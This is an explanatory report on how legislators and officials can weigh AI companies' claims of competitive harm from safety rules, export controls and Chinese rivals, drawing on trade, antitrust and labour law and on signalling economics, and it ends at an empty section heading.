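# Claims by AI companies that regulation or foreign rivals harm them: how to assess the evidence

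## Who claims competitive harm, and from what

Competitive harm is a loss of sales, profit, capability or market position relative to rivals, compared with what would have happened without the rule or conduct that the company blames. Firms in many industries complain of it when a government proposes new rules, and AI developers and chip makers have complained of it regularly since 2023. They mainly blame safety rules for AI models, limits on the export of advanced chips, and the conduct of Chinese competitors. The United States government has also cited competition as its reason for postponing one AI measure, and has joined the companies in arguing that differing state laws hold the industry back.

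### The speakers

The best-known complaints come from frontier developers, the companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models. In the United States these include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Rules on testing and documenting advanced models apply to them first. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, complain about export controls. They sell the specialised processors that supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Google has a stake in both kinds of rules because it develops models and also rents out computing power through its cloud business.

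Small developers and their investors argue that start-ups have fewer people and less money to handle compliance. Trade associations often make this argument for them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, chief executive of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a Washington panel that inconsistent state rules could cost smaller businesses most. He also said some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult.

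Officials also repeat the companies' claims as their own. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law professor's critique of this argument, sets Vance's words beside very similar ones from OpenAI and Google. According to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*, Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to the US government, urged other countries at a meeting of the G20 group of large economies to apply existing laws to AI before writing new ones, so as not to lose competitiveness. Industry leaders do not all agree, however. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, asked the same governments to establish safety testing.

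### The rules and practices at issue

Safety rules for AI impose legal duties on the companies that build or deploy models. Many of the recent American ones concern disclosure. Keith reports, for example, that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect staff who reveal problems. California and New York already have laws on the safety of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act is much more comprehensive.

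AI companies want Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, that is, to override them with a national law, because the states have legislated on AI faster than Congress has. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that contained a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban never became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists the Senate among the places where technology companies lost the fight over pre-emption. President Donald Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds.

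Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that there was still no statute at the end of November 2026. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, wanted a version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one.

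Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips, chiefly to keep China from getting computing power. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 countries could import American AI chips without a cap. Most countries were in a middle tier with limits, and China was in the lowest. The rule was meant to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through third countries. Export controls are still disputed, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties to tighten them through the year-end defence bill.

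Complaints about Chinese developers also refer to open-weight models and distillation. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so that anyone can run or adapt it. Companies that charge for access to their own models then have to compete with a model that customers can run without paying its developer. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can save the developer of the new model part of the cost of the original research, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission.

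### Four types of claim

A public consultation in early 2025 produced an unusually full record of what companies say. On 6 February, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on an AI Action Plan to preserve American leadership in AI. Comments closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal programme for networking and information technology research, published 10,068 responses. OpenAI's and Google's responses, both dated 13 March, and later statements contain four claims.

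The simplest claim is that the burden of complying with a rule, in money, staff time and possible product delays, is out of proportion to any benefit. In the American debate, the claim usually concerns the number of rules as much as their content. NetChoice (2025), a trade association of internet companies, told the government on 27 October 2025 that a patchwork of 50 state regimes "creates impossible compliance burdens". By March of that year, OpenAI had counted 781 AI-related bills before state legislatures, all still proposals. At the panel in December 2026, Schruers gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the collection or retention of personal information that could be used to do so. He also feared that states would define AI products differently, leaving developers unsure which rules applied to them.

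A claim about cost becomes a claim about national rivalry once the company adds that its foreign competitor escapes the rule. The harm is then that the rule lets the foreign rival overtake. OpenAI (2025) listed among China's strategic advantages its "ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". Regulatory arbitrage here means gaining from the difference between two sets of rules. The argument has three steps:

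- States pass their own AI laws, some of them on the European model.
- Governments can enforce these laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
- The American companies therefore carry a burden that their rivals do not, at a time when, in OpenAI's account, the American lead is narrow and shrinking.

OpenAI made a similar argument about copyright. It wrote that Chinese developers probably have access to all the same training data and are unlikely to respect foreign restrictions on its use, so such restrictions disadvantage American labs and do little to protect creators.

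In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google wrote that the world is in an AI competition and that "policy decisions will determine the outcome". It asked for federal pre-emption of state laws on frontier models, arguing that fragmented rules would slow development. OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government in which participating companies would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. In both submissions, the companies present the harm as falling on the country as well as on themselves, which gives officials a reason to act that a complaint about legal fees would not.

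Companies also complain that export controls hand foreign markets to foreign suppliers. They argue that a buyer abroad who cannot get an American chip will buy another one, that the foreign supplier can spend the revenue on a better product, and that the American company may not win the customer back when the control ends. The chief example is Nvidia's loss of sales in China. Google made a milder form of the complaint in its submission of 13 March 2025, which warned against "undue competitive disadvantages for U.S. companies". Google was concerned about the diffusion rule, which it thought burdened American cloud providers disproportionately.

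The companies disagreed about export controls. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, compared their proposals and found that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier of the diffusion rule, while Anthropic wanted tighter limits on countries in the middle tier. Anthropic also asked the government to close what it regarded as a gap in the controls by extending them to the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under the existing rules. Nvidia would count the blocked sales as losses.

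Finally, a company may say that a foreign rival competes unfairly, and ask for action against the rival rather than relief from a rule. OpenAI wrote on 13 March 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". It also expected the Chinese government to pressure countries that need infrastructure funds into adopting Chinese AI systems, as the company said had happened with the equipment maker Huawei. Its proposals included internationally coordinated bans on Huawei chips. The accusations of distillation also belong to this group.

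A single document can contain several of these claims, as OpenAI's does, and a company's position can change. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in a submission signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI laboratories. Lehane's reason, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, was that if enough large states passed matching laws, they would in effect create the national standard that Congress had not, an approach he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI still objected to a patchwork of state laws, but now saw matching state laws as a way to avoid one.

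### The testing order of May and June 2026

An episode in the same month shows what such a claim can achieve. Anthropic had limited the release of its model Mythos because of the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyber attacks, and the White House prepared an executive order in response. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the draft would have let AI companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

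Trump was due to sign on 21 May. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, had telephoned Trump that morning. Earlier in the week, Sacks had reportedly said he would not oppose the order. According to press reports, he argued to Trump that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime in practice, which would slow the release of American models and let China gain the lead. He also feared that a later administration could make the review compulsory. The draft stated that it created no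 mandatory licensing or approval requirement, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026).

It is uncertain how much the argument about China decided the matter, though Trump publicly gave the lead over China as his reason. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was simpler, that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Agencies had also quarrelled over which of them should run the testing. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credits Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks with persuading the White House to call off the signing. Musk denied this, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation.

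On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. News reports such as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) say this period comes before public release. Under the order, it comes before release to "other trusted partners", which may happen earlier than public release. Also under the order, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

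Trump signed the order twelve days after the cancellation, by which time its testing period had shrunk by two thirds. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, calls it a slightly slimmed-down version of the first draft. He expects opponents to cite competition with China against any attempt to strengthen the order, although China has binding AI rules of its own.

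The accounts by Axios, Kahn and Semafor contain no estimate of how long a voluntary test would have delayed a model, or of how much that delay would have helped a Chinese developer. The companies have much of the information needed for an estimate, such as how long their models already wait between the end of training and release, how many people work on complying with a state law, and which customers bought elsewhere and the reasons they gave. The companies also have an interest in the government believing them. Legislators, officials and journalists have to reach a view without access to these records, and the following sections examine how they can distinguish actual harm from advocacy.

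## What counts as competitive harm

Competitive harm involves comparing a firm's position with that of its rivals and with the counterfactual, or what would otherwise have happened. A rule can harm a firm whose sales doubled if they would have tripled without it, and sales can collapse without any harm from the rule if customers were leaving anyway.

### The full form of a claim

A testable claim specifies how much a particular rule weakens a firm's position against a particular rival, compared with no rule, and also through what channel and by what date. An invented example is the claim that, by the end of 2027, a state's testing law will put Company A's next model on sale six weeks after Company B's, because A must wait for an outside audit and B, which does no business in the state, does not. An official can ask A for its release schedule and the auditor for its waiting times, and check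 in 2027 which model came out first.

Most public statements are much less complete. NetChoice's complaint about the burden of 50 state regimes includes a cause and a channel, but no rival, amount or date. President Trump named a rival, China, when he explained why he called off the testing order, but he gave no amount. Such statements may be true, but nobody can check them until someone fills in the missing parts.

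Comparing a rule with no rule requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. If a developer would spend $8 million a year on safety testing anyway, and a law requires it to spend $10 million, the law costs it $2 million. If Congress would have passed a similar law had the states not acted, the state laws cost only what they add to the cost of the federal one. A company that reports its whole safety budget as the cost of regulation has not subtracted what it would have spent anyway.

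### A fixed cost of $10 million

Cost is the most common substitute for harm in these debates. Suppose a safety law costs every firm it binds $10 million a year in staff, audits and paperwork, regardless of revenue. The table shows the burden on a large domestic firm, a small domestic firm, and a foreign rival with $5 billion in revenue. The law binds the foreign rival only if that firm sells in the country that passed the law.

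| Firm | Annual revenue | Annual cost of the law | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large domestic firm | $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02% |
| Small domestic firm | $50 million | $10 million | 20% |
| Foreign rival, if it sells in the country | $5 billion | $10 million | 0.2% |
| Foreign rival, if it stays out | $5 billion | $0 | 0% |

The large firm takes in $10 million in less than two hours, and the small firm takes 73 days. The law causes competitive harm to the small firm relative to the large one. The large firm has an extra cost, but its competitive position is, if anything, stronger.

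Whether the law puts the large firm at a disadvantage to its foreign rival depends on where the two compete. In the country that passed the law, both pay, and the cost is a larger share of the foreign firm's revenue. If the foreign firm stays out of that country, it pays nothing but wins no customers there. The two may still compete in other countries, where the large firm bears a cost that its rival does not. The claim about foreign rivals is sound to that extent, although the cost in this example is 0.02% of revenue. The example also assumes that a firm must sell in a country to win users there, which is not true for the developer of an open-weight model. Whether a law reaches that developer depends on the law's wording and on how well the government can enforce it abroad.

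A rule can delay a company's products as well as add to its expenses. If the large firm has to hold back a product that would bring in $1 billion a month for 30 days, it postpones a hundred times as much revenue as it spends on paperwork. A large firm's serious complaint is therefore more likely to be about a delay or a forbidden product than about legal bills. Even then, the rule weakens the firm's competitive position only if its rivals are not held back too.

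Many laws exempt small firms. Suppose this one applies only to firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The small firm then pays nothing, and a trade association that opposes the law on behalf of start-ups has to explain how it still affects them, for instance because large developers add conditions to the contracts under which start-ups use their models. The threshold also creates a problem for growing firms. A firm with $500 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin earns $50 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it pays $10 million and has to reach $600 million in revenue before it earns $50 million again. If the foreign rival makes only $200 million of its $5 billion in the regulated country, the law applies to it only if the threshold is based on worldwide rather than local revenue.

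### Who ends up paying

Some rules, such as a duty to have staff review certain uses of a model, cost a firm more as it sells more. Firms can pass part of this cost on to customers, and how much depends on whether their rivals bear it too. A textbook economic model of two firms selling the same service shows the difference. Each firm decides how much to supply, at a cost of $10 per unit, and customers together buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. Each firm then sells 30 units at $40 each and makes a profit of $900.

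- If a rule adds $3 per unit to the costs of both firms, the price rises to $42. Each sells 29 units and earns $841.
- If the rule adds $3 to the costs of one firm only, the price rises to $41. The bound firm sells 28 units and earns $784, while its rival sells 31 and earns $961.

In the first case, both firms make less profit and customers pay $2 of the $3 through higher prices, but neither firm has suffered competitive harm because each still has half the market. In the second case, the firm bound by the rule has suffered competitive harm, because it loses profit and customers while its rival gains both.

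A fixed cost, by contrast, gives a firm no reason to change its price in the short run, because the price that earned it the most before the $10 million bill still earns it the most afterwards. To recover the money from its customers, the small firm in the table would have to raise a $20 subscription to $24 without losing any of them, while the large firm would need an increase of less than half a cent. Customers feel the effect later, if the small firm leaves the market. In the two-firm model, a firm left alone raises the price from $40 to $55, and its profit before the fixed cost rises from $900 to $2,025. Economists would call this harm to competition, because customers pay more as a result of weaker rivalry, but the surviving firm has suffered no competitive harm.

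### Harm to a nation, and gains that were never lawful

When officials repeat companies' claims, they usually speak of harm to the country. If a rule causes one American developer to lose a customer to another, the first has suffered competitive harm, but the country may have lost nothing. Governments also impose losses on companies deliberately. An export control on chips works by preventing sales, which reduces the chip maker's revenue and denies the buyer computing power. The lost revenue alone does not show that the policy has failed. A claim of harm to the country needs to specify how much capability or security the country loses, relative to which other country, and by when.

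A company may also lose a gain it had no right to, and that loss does not count as competitive harm. Suppose a developer trained a model on material for which the law already required permission, and a court orders it to pay for a licence. The developer is worse off than before, and worse off than a foreign rival that pays nothing, but it should be compared with a developer that obeyed the law from the start. The loss would count if the law had allowed the use and a new rule restricted it. OpenAI's warning that copyright restrictions would favour Chinese developers therefore depends partly on what copyright law already allows.

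### Material injury in trade law

Trade law has a long-established method for separating one cause of a loss from the others. Governments may put extra duties on dumped imports. A World Trade Organization treaty, the *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, defines a product as dumped if it enters another country's commerce at less than its normal value, which is usually the price in the exporter's home market. To justify the duty, the importing country must also find that the dumped goods have injured its industry. The U.S. Trade Representative's *U.S. Third Party Submission* (2016), filed in a dispute about wood pulp, quotes the treaty's requirement that this finding rest on "positive evidence".

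In the United States, the International Trade Commission makes this finding. American law defines material injury as "harm which is not inconsequential, immaterial, or unimportant", a low standard. The Commission considers the volume of the imports, their effect on prices and their impact on domestic producers. It must then find that the injury occurred "by reason of" the dumped imports. This is harder to establish, as a case about memory chips showed.

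In 1997 the American chip maker Micron complained of dumped memory chips from Taiwan and South Korea. American producers had gone from profit to heavy losses, and no party disputed that they had suffered material injury. Taiwanese imports, measured in bits of memory, had nearly tripled since 1994 and had overall undersold American chips. Two members of the International Trade Commission voted on Taiwan and split, and under the statute a tie counts as a finding of injury. The trade court twice sent the decision back for a better explanation of what had caused the injury. The second time, three new commissioners joined the case and the Commission reversed its finding. The Federal Circuit upheld the reversal in *Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association v. International Trade Commission* (2001).

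The industry had done much of the damage itself. Producers had expected 80% of personal computers to need this kind of memory, but fewer than 20% did. Producers had built new factories to meet the expected demand, and buyers had hoarded chips for fear of a shortage. Prices collapsed for everyone, and newer chips became cheaper as makers learned to produce them more efficiently. Between 1994 and 1997 the American share of the market by quantity fell from about 49% to about 34%. Most of that share went to other foreign suppliers, mainly Korean and Japanese, whose share rose from 42% to 54.5%, while Taiwan's stayed between about 9% and 11.5%. In the two worst years, Taiwanese chips were often more expensive than American ones. The Federal Circuit accepted that Taiwanese imports had done some harm, but also that their contribution was too small to count.

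Trade lawyers call the principle behind this result non-attribution, which means that the authority must not blame the imports for damage that other causes did. Under American law, the Commission must examine the other causes closely enough to be sure that it is not attributing their effects to the imports, but it need not measure each one separately. WTO law has a similar requirement, but how to meet it is disputed. Gascoigne (2020) reports in *The Determination of Causation in the Application of Trade Remedies* that the WTO's Appellate Body has consistently held that imports need not be the only cause of the injury, which led many commentators to ask why authorities should separate the causes at all. She proposes that the imports' contribution should have to reach a minimum threshold, and that authorities should use econometric tests to estimate how much each cause contributed.

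This test suits complaints about Chinese developers fairly well. An American company that blames cheap Chinese models for lost customers would have to show that the customers went to those models, and that price competition among American companies or its own weaker products do not explain the loss. The test is also useful for complaints about rules. If a chip maker's sales in China fall after an export control, the control may be the cause, but so may better Chinese chips or a Chinese policy of buying domestic chips. A company making a careful claim would address all three.

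The legal test covers imports, not a government's own rules. It concerns the condition of a whole domestic industry, so one company's loss to a domestic rival does not count. It also relies on prices and quantities. The Commission could compare six memory products over four years, but an open-weight model has no comparable import price, and downloads are a poor measure of lost sales.

### Antitrust injury

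Trade law protects producers. The Federal Circuit described an earlier case in which a commissioner had wrongly considered injury to competition when the statute required her to consider injury to the industry. Antitrust law gives priority to protecting competition, so companies cannot always recover real losses under it.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977). Brunswick, one of the two largest makers of bowling equipment, had sold lanes and automatic pinsetters on credit during a boom. When the boom ended, many bowling centres could not pay, and Brunswick took over some of those it expected to run with positive cash flow. Three competing centres sued. They argued that a company of Brunswick's size could drive small rivals out of business, and they sought the extra profit they would have made if the failing centres had closed. A jury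 awarded them $2,358,030, which the trial court tripled, as the antitrust statute requires.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim for damages. Brunswick no longer disputed that a jury could find the takeovers unlawful, or that the evidence could show that its rivals would have earned more without them. In this report's terms, the rivals had a rule-breaker, a counterfactual and an amount. The Court held that they also had to show antitrust injury, meaning a loss of the kind that the antitrust laws exist to prevent and that results from whatever made the conduct unlawful. The takeovers, if unlawful, were so because they brought a rich parent company into a market of small ones. The rivals would have lost the same profit if the failing centres had found new loans or a small buyer. They were in effect complaining that Brunswick had preserved competition, and the antitrust laws serve "the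 protection of competition, not competitors". In another case, the U.S. Supreme Court (1986) applied the requirement to companies that seek an injunction rather than damages.

Most complaints about low-priced Chinese models would be hard to sustain under this test. A developer that has to cut its prices because a rival offers a good model for less has suffered competitive harm, but its customers have gained. The rival must also have acted wrongly, and the loss must result from that conduct. If a Chinese company improved its model by distilling an American one without permission, the American company's damage is the business it lost because of the distillation. The customers it would have lost anyway, to the cheaper model the Chinese company could have built without distillation, do not count.

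The test also helps with safety rules. A fixed cost that keeps start-ups out of the market weakens competition, which gives customers a reason to object. They have much less reason to object to a rule that only reduces the largest developers' profits, unless it also slows the products they want. But antitrust law is a poor guide to claims about national security, because a test based on competition doesn't account for military goals. A government may want its own companies to lead in AI for military reasons even if customers would be better off with the foreign product.

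### Inability to pay and inability to compete

When an employer tells its workers it cannot afford a pay rise, only the employer has the accounts. A company that tells legislators it cannot afford a rule is in much the same position. American labour law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, and the courts had to decide how that duty applies to an employer's claim that it cannot afford a rise.

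In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956), a union had asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour. The company said that anything above 2.5 cents would put it out of business, but refused to show any records. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces collective bargaining law, found that the company had acted in bad faith, and the Court agreed. The Court wrote that an argument important enough to make in bargaining is "important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy". The Board had asked only for reasonable proof, and the Court added that the duty to provide it does not arise automatically in every case. Three justices dissented in part because they thought the Board had based its finding on the refusal alone, when it should have considered the company's conduct as a whole.

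The NLRB's *Nielsen Lithographing Co* (1991) concerned a printing company that wanted to cut pay and benefits because, it said, rivals with lower labour costs were taking its business. The company supplied charts of its labour costs and falling sales. When the union asked for financial statements, tax returns and the documents the company had given its banks, the company's negotiator refused, saying, "We're making money, but we're not competitive." The Board at first ruled for the union, but it ruled for the company after a federal appeals court set that decision aside.

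The majority distinguished an employer that cannot pay from one that does not want to. A company at a competitive disadvantage may eventually fail but still be well able to pay for the term of the next contract, and it must open its books only if it claims that it cannot. Oviatt, a member of the majority, also expected disclosure to prolong the dispute. To check whether a company will still be competitive in two or three years, the union would need to know its future costs, investments and prices, the state of the market, and its competitors' plans, which are mostly secret. Even with the same figures, reasonable people could disagree.

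The Board's chairman, Stephens, dissented. He agreed that a vague warning about the future would not require the company to open its books. But he thought this company had gone further by saying that it was already losing work, that employees had already lost jobs, and that more losses would follow without concessions. Those were statements about the present, which records could confirm or refute. He would also have matched the disclosure to the claim. An employer that merely compared its labour costs with those of rivals would owe the union information about wages and the market, but could keep its other accounts private.

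Later disputes depended on how employers had worded their claims. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (2003), the employer Lakeland refused to produce its records, arguing that it had never based its position on an inability to pay. The Ninth Circuit (2006) held that another employer, American Polystyrene, had clearly claimed it could not pay and had to produce documents, although the Board had decided the opposite. A rule that depends on the words "cannot pay" gives a well-advised company good reason to avoid using them.

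AI companies make both kinds of claim. When a company says that compliance is impossible, its claim resembles the one in Truitt, and a legislator can reasonably ask for its budget and staff numbers and ask which product it would have to withdraw. The claim that a rule will let China take the lead resembles the one in Nielsen. Oviatt's objection applies even more strongly here, since anyone making an estimate would need to know the plans of Chinese developers and their government as well as the company's.

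The comparison partly fails because a company has no legal duty to bargain in good faith with a legislature, so it faces no legal consequence like Truitt's if it refuses to show evidence. A union can also refuse a concession and strike if it doubts an unproven claim. If a legislature accepts such a claim, the public may go without a protection for years. The difficulty of verifying a forecast was a reason to excuse Nielsen from disclosure, but it is not a reason for legislators to believe the forecast.

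Stephens's approach is more useful to a legislator than the majority's. Much of what companies say about rules concerns current or recent events, such as a launch they postponed, a state they left, or a customer who bought elsewhere. A company can document these with a few records, in confidence if necessary, without disclosing all its accounts.

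## Why companies overstate harm, and why some ask for rules

Officials usually have to ask companies what a rule will cost them, because the companies hold most of the records. Outsiders can estimate the cost, but only roughly and late. The companies also benefit if officials overestimate the cost.

Suppose a rule is worth $50 million a year to the public and costs a company either $20 million or $80 million. An official wants to keep the rule if the cost is $20 million and drop it if the cost is $80 million. The company would prefer no rule in either case, so it says $80 million in both. Once the official understands this, they can't learn the true cost from the company's figure, and a company whose cost really is $80 million can't convince them by saying so.

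### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry information if the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing, but becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

A simple version of their model, with invented amounts, shows why. A rule costs a company between nothing and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The official wants to grant relief equal to the cost, and the company wants $10 million more than that. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the relief it wants and the relief granted. If the official believed exact figures, a company with a cost of $40 million would report $50 million. The official would learn to subtract $10 million, the company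 would add more, and the official could no longer infer the cost from an exact figure.

The company can still credibly say whether its cost is below or above $30 million. The official then grants $15 million or $65 million, the averages of the two ranges. A company whose cost is exactly $30 million wants $40 million, and both grants miss that by $25 million. Companies with lower costs therefore prefer the smaller grant, and companies with higher costs prefer the larger one, so neither group has a reason to lie. If the company wants $25 million or more above its cost, even this claim is not credible, and the official does best to ignore it and grant $50 million.

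A company that accepts a law requiring incident reports but wants 30 days to file instead of 15 is fairly close to the legislature's position, so its account of the practical difficulty deserves some weight. A company that wants the law repealed would describe the difficulty as severe whether or not it was.

Reputation and the law discourage some exaggeration. A company that deals with the same officials every year loses credibility if they catch it exaggerating, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But officials can only catch exaggeration in claims they can later check. If a company warns that a rule will end the country's lead in ten years' time, officials can't check the warning until then.

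### Acts that would be too expensive to fake

A company can make its claim more credible with a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive if the claim were false. The idea comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which workers get an education to show employers an ability that employers cannot observe.

Suppose a company earns $50 million a year in a state before the state passes a safety law. If compliance costs $80 million a year, the company saves $30 million a year by leaving, but if compliance costs $20 million a year, it forgoes $30 million a year by leaving. A permanent departure is therefore good evidence that the law costs the company more than $50 million a year.

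A temporary departure is weaker evidence. The company with the low cost loses only $2.5 million by staying away for a month. If its absence raises the chance of repeal by 20 percentage points, it can expect to save $4 million in the first year alone, so bluffing is profitable. An official who sees a company withdraw a product should ask how much revenue the company is losing and how easily it could return.

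### When silence is informative

Companies hold records such as invoices, timesheets and launch schedules, and they choose whether to show them. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed why a listener should be suspicious of a seller who holds back evidence. Their argument also applies to companies that complain about a rule but withhold such records.

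Suppose four companies have compliance costs of $20 million, $40 million, $60 million and $80 million. The official again grants each one relief equal to the cost he believes it has. If all four stay silent, he assumes the average, $50 million. The companies with costs of $60 million and $80 million do better by showing their records. The official then knows that a silent company's cost is $20 million or $40 million, so he assumes $30 million. The $40 million company therefore shows its records too. Only the $20 million company stays silent, so the official can infer its cost.

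This works only if the companies have records they cannot falsify, the official knows the records exist, and showing them costs little. Suppose each company would lose $15 million by disclosing, because rivals would learn its plans. The two companies with the highest costs still disclose. The company with a $40 million cost would gain only $10 million in relief, so it stays silent, as does the company with a $20 million cost. If the official can promise confidentiality, disclosure costs less, and the official has more reason to be suspicious of a company that still refuses.

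For much of the AI debate, the records do not exist. If a company complains about the hours it spent on a state's reporting law last year but gives no figures, a legislator can reasonably suspect that the hours were few. The legislator can infer little from the company's failure to document China's position in 2030. The inference is also harder to draw when a trade association complains, because it can do so on its members' behalf without holding their records.

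### How far a claim should change an estimate

Suppose that, before hearing from anyone, an official thinks a proposed rule has a 20% chance of doing serious harm. From experience, she expects companies to claim serious harm for 95% of the rules that would cause it and 80% of the rules that would not. Out of 1,000 such rules, 200 would be harmful, and companies would complain about 190 of those and 640 of the other 800. A complaint should therefore raise her estimate from 20% to only about 23% (190 of 830 cases).

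Now suppose that companies take some costly step, such as giving up a profitable market, in 60% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. They would then take it for 120 harmful rules and 40 others, so the official should raise her estimate to 75%. The table also shows what she should conclude if the claim or the step is missing.

| What the official observes | How often, if the harm is serious | How often, if it is not | Her estimate afterwards |
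|---|---|---|---|
| Companies claim harm | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| Companies make no claim | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Companies take a costly step | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Companies take no costly step | 40% | 95% | 10% |

Statisticians call the ratio between the two rates the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. A prior of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The claim has a ratio of about 1.2, so it hardly changes those odds, while the costly step has a ratio of 12, so it raises them to 3 to 1.

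Repeated complaints add evidence only if the companies are independent. If ten companies each reached their own view and all complained, the estimate would rise to about 58%, but it should stay near 23% if all ten signed one letter drafted by a trade association. Bluffing also makes the costly step weaker evidence. If companies with false claims took that step in 30% of cases instead of 5%, the official's estimate would rise only to 33%.

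These rates are invented. A legislator can estimate better ones from how often an industry's past warnings came true and from what companies did after a rule they had opposed took effect.

### Rules that hurt rivals more

Since George Stigler published *The Theory of Economic Regulation* in 1971, economists have suspected that companies may ask for rules because they expect to benefit from them, so asking for rules that will cost them money is not necessarily a sign of good faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Stigler's main conclusion, that regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler argued that the state can give an industry things it cannot easily get for itself, including control over who may enter. He tested his theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States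 allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where the railways mostly carried long-distance freight, which trucks threatened less.

Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees. Dickinson expects it in AI because a few large companies gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while the cost is spread over a public that hardly notices it. He concludes that legislators should rely on general law, such as liability for negligence, and rarely write rules for a particular technology. That conclusion would also suit a company that wants no new rules, so an industry can benefit from the theory of capture too.

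In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how such rules win support. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, had a financial reason to want the same laws because their legal competitors had to close.

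In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In the earlier example, two firms each sold 30 units at $40 and earned $900. Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to the large firm's costs and $5 to its rival's. The price rises to $42. The large firm sells 31 units and earns $961, while the rival sells 27 and earns $729. In this model, a firm gains from any rule that adds small costs, as long as the rule adds less than half as much per unit to the firm's costs as to its rival's.

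AI development has features that make this strategy plausible. Vipra and Korinek (2023) pointed out in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, that the most capable models are very expensive to train and cheap to run, so the market tends towards a few large producers. They warned that leading companies could lobby strategically to keep others out and that concentration could lead to regulatory capture. They also thought that a market with few producers needs more regulation of quality and safety, because customers cannot easily switch to another company when a product is bad.

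A rule's design affects which companies can use it against competitors. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a law with a fixed technical threshold may at first cover only the most advanced models but end up covering many small firms as the technology improves. A large developer could support such a law knowing that its future competitors will have to comply. Ball favors regulating the company rather than the model.

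### Anthropic and chip controls

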